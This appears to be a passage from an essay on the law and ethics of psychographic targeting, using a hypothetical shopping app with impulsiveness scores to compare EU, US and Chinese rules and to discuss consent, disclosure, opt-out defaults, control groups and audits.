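Suppose a shopping app gives each customer an impulsiveness score from 0 to 100, based on how quickly they check out and how often they buy after midnight. Customers who score above 80 get a 20% discount at 11 pm, with a one-hour countdown and the offer of a one-tap loan. Everyone else gets the same discount by email in the morning, valid for a week.

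**The ban on exploiting vulnerability** does not list impulsiveness, so a high score alone probably does not trigger it. But the score could be a proxy for a vulnerability the ban does list, such as youth, serious debt or a disability that affects self-control. The company should check who scores above 80. If it finds that many of these customers are deep in debt and keeps offering them loans that are likely to do them serious harm, the ban could apply.

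**The ban on manipulation** is less clear-cut. The score picks out people who find it hard to resist an offer, and the late hour and countdown give them less time to think, so there is a good case that the method is manipulative. To measure the effect, the company could send the week-long offer to a random half of the high scorers. Suppose 4% of them buy something, compared with 9% of those who get the countdown. Both groups get the same discount, so the extra 5 percentage points come from the timing, the countdown and the loan. This difference would not prove that anyone's judgement was impaired, since some people may simply like quick loans. A high rate of returns and regret among countdown buyers would be stronger evidence.

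The case for applying the ban is weakest on harm. If each extra buyer spends €30 on a shirt, the ban almost certainly does not apply. But if people with little money take out loan after loan, the harm can become significant, and a company that can see the missed repayments could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

Data protection law applies even when the product is a shirt. The company must have a legal basis for scoring customers and must tell them about the score. They would learn very little from "we personalise your experience". If a customer objects to being profiled for marketing, the company must stop. The score is probably not special-category data unless it reveals something about health.

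**The DSA**'s advertising rules would apply if the app is a marketplace where other companies pay to promote their goods. The app would then have to tell users the main reasons for showing them each advert, including the impulsiveness score, and exclude minors from this targeting. An app that sells only its own goods is not a platform, so these rules would not apply.

**Consumer law** is probably the best route for a regulator. If the discount is still available the next day, the countdown is false and therefore illegal, whatever the customer's score. If the countdown is genuine, a regulator could still argue that the targeting and timing together put undue pressure on customers, and would not have to show significant harm. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act might cover the countdown. Article 12 would not cover the targeting, because impulsiveness is not special-category data,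 and Article 13 would apply only if the app also varied its prices.

The company would take a further risk by selling the scores. The AI Act bans scoring people on inferred personality when the score leads to worse treatment in an unrelated context. An insurer that raised premiums for impulsive shoppers could fall under this ban.

### The United States and China

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's bans, but its Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a law against unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

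The FTC's case against Cambridge Analytica was about deception, because the app had promised not to collect identifiable data. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Neither case established that tailoring a message to someone's personality is illegal.

The unfairness test could still apply to the impulsiveness app. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a small harm to many people can be substantial, so a million losses of $5 might count in the United States, although they would probably fall outside the AI Act. The company would reply that customers could easily have ignored the offer. A regulator would need evidence that these customers could not easily have done so, and the company's own score might provide it.

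California's privacy law counts inferences about a person's psychological trends and predispositions as personal information, so residents can ask a company what it has inferred about them. The law also does not accept agreement obtained through dark patterns (designs that trick or pressure people) as valid consent. A 2025 New York law requires sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price.

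China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, apply more directly to the app. Companies may not build algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. They must let users turn off recommendations based on personal characteristics and delete the personal labels used to make them. They also may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. As written, the rules would restrict the impulsiveness app more than EU or US law would, though much depends on how officials interpret "excessive".

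### Consent that people understand

When a company asks people for consent to infer a trait, it should name the trait and say how it will use the estimate, for example, "We will estimate how impulsive you are and use this to time our offers." A general agreement to personalisation does not meet this standard.

The design of a consent notice strongly affects whether people consent. In an experiment that Midas Nouwens and colleagues reported in 2020, removing the "reject" button from the first page of a website's consent notice raised the share of people who consented by 22 to 23 percentage points. A high consent rate is therefore poor evidence that people want the profiling. The EDPB accordingly wants platforms that offer recommendations with and without profiling to present both options equally.

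A company can test whether consent was informed by waiting a day and then asking a sample of the people who agreed what they agreed to. If most of them cannot say that the company estimates their impulsiveness, the company should rewrite its consent request. It can also show people their scores and ask whether they still agree, which lets them correct wrong estimates.

### Explaining why someone sees a message

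Telling people honestly why they are seeing an advert can reduce a company's sales. In experiments published in 2019, Tami Kim, Kate Barasz and Leslie John found that adverts were less effective when people learned that the company had inferred information about them than when they learned it had used information they had provided. This gives companies a reason to be vague. For example, a company that aimed an advert at anxious people in Spain might tell them only that they are seeing it because they live in Spain, which is true but incomplete.

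The philosopher Stefano Calboli has proposed personalising the disclosure itself. Since people differ in how they respond to nudges, they may also differ in which explanation they understand. A customer who likes detail could see how the app calculated her score, and one in a hurry could see a single sentence.

An experiment by Philipp Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, published in 2021, gives the idea some indirect support. They asked people to identify which adverts targeted their own personality. Reading a description of the trait did not help, but filling in a short questionnaire about themselves improved their accuracy by up to 26 percentage points, even if they never saw their results. Making the explanation about the reader seems to help, though this may not require a tailored text.

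A weakness of personalised disclosure is that the company would be tailoring the warning as well as the advert. An algorithm that maximises sales would learn which explanation leaves each customer least suspicious. The company should therefore choose explanations by how well people understand them, and an outsider should check the results. The company should also use only data it already holds, because collecting more data about people to explain how their data is used would be self-defeating.

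### Opt-outs and defaults

An opt-out leaves profiling on until the customer turns it off. It costs the company little and helps people who feel strongly about profiling, but many people keep the default. Impulsive shoppers may be especially unlikely to check the settings before the next offer arrives.

The same dispute has arisen over autoplay, endless scrolling and other features that can encourage compulsive use. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would mostly require companies to give users a way to turn them off. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. She fears that companies will make the controls so annoying that people blame the law, as with cookie banners.

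It is better to have profiling off by default for traits that a company could use against someone, such as impulsiveness or anxiety. Customers who would benefit can still turn it on, for example to get a warning when they are about to overspend. The switch also has to stop the profiling itself. The EDPB says a platform should not keep collecting data for profiling while someone is using the version without profiling.

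### Safeguards that do not rely on the customer

Consent, disclosure and opt-outs all require some effort from customers. A data trust would shift more of that effort to a trustee, who manages many people's data and has a legal duty to act in their interest. A trustee for 100,000 shoppers could refuse to let the app calculate impulsiveness scores, or allow them only for spending warnings. The trustee would have far more bargaining power than a single shopper. But few data trusts have operated, so there is little evidence that they work. It is also unclear who would pay the trustee, and one who depended on fees from the app would have a conflict of interest.

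Ethics review is much more established in universities than in companies. In 2012 Facebook changed the mix of positive and negative posts that almost 700,000 users saw, to find out whether moods spread. Researchers at Cornell University helped with the study, but the university's review board decided that it did not need to review the work because Facebook had run the experiment. An organisation can avoid this gap by giving reviewers outside the product team the power to stop its experiments. These reviewers should check the algorithm's goal as well as sample messages.

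A company can measure the system's effects over months or years by keeping a permanent control group, a random share of customers who never receive the tailored messages. This group also provides evidence for the legal tests, which depend on what people would otherwise have done. Withholding a useful service from a control group can be unfair, but this is hardly a concern with a countdown and a loan.

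The control group has to be large enough to reveal harm to a minority. Suppose 20,000 of the app's million customers are heavily in debt, and its offers raise the share of them who miss a payment from 10% to 12%. If the company keeps 5% of all customers in the control group, only 1,000 of those will be heavily in debt, and the company will have about an even chance of detecting the increase. Keeping 10% of the indebted customers in the control group would raise that chance to about 80%.

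An auditor should ask for the effects on each subgroup, with margins of error. These should cover outcomes such as debt, returns and complaints as well as sales. A finding of "no significant harm among indebted customers" is not reassuring if the control group was too small for the test to detect harm. The auditor also needs access to the logs, because a company that chooses the subgroups can leave out the one that fares worst. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their algorithms and commission independent audits every year, but a medium-sized shopping app has no such duty.

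Companies sometimes hesitate to measure harm because the results could be used against them. But under the Commission's guidelines, it matters whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. A company that never measured harm would struggle to show that it had taken precautions.

### What the public accepts

People object to some kinds of personalisation much more than others. In 2021 Anastasia Kozyreva and colleagues published surveys of about 3,200 people in Germany, Great Britain and the United States. People in all three countries objected to personalised political campaigning and to the use of sensitive information, whatever their politics. Germans and Britons also objected to personalised news. Depending on the country, 64% to 75% of people found personalised services more acceptable than collecting the data those services need.

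The Commission's consultation on the Digital Fairness Act suggests that many people also want to choose for themselves. Among respondents who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such features off unless the consumer opted in. These respondents chose to take part and already favoured EU action, so the figure does not represent the general public.

Surveys are more useful for finding out what would upset people than for deciding what is right. Most people might accept tailoring that harms a small minority, and few respondents have seen how a trait score affects the messages they get.

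### Where law and ethics part

Some tailoring is wrong but probably legal. An insurer that shows frightening adverts to anxious people may comply with the AI Act, because anxiety is not always a disability and an unnecessary policy may not be a significant harm. In its guidelines, the Commission accepts a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because it is unlikely to do them significant harm. On most philosophical accounts of manipulation, the chatbot should at least ask for the smoker's consent first.

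The law can also forbid tailoring that seems harmless or even helpful. Suppose a woman with asthma asks a social network to use her diagnosis to show her adverts for local support groups. She understands what she is asking for and would benefit from it, but the DSA bans such adverts even with her explicit consent. The ban is defensible because platforms have often obtained consent from people who did not understand what they were agreeing to, and a regulator can enforce a flat ban more easily than it can check millions of agreements. She also loses little, because she can still join a support group's mailing list and tell the group about her asthma. The group can then tailor its messages to her condition if she explicitly consents.
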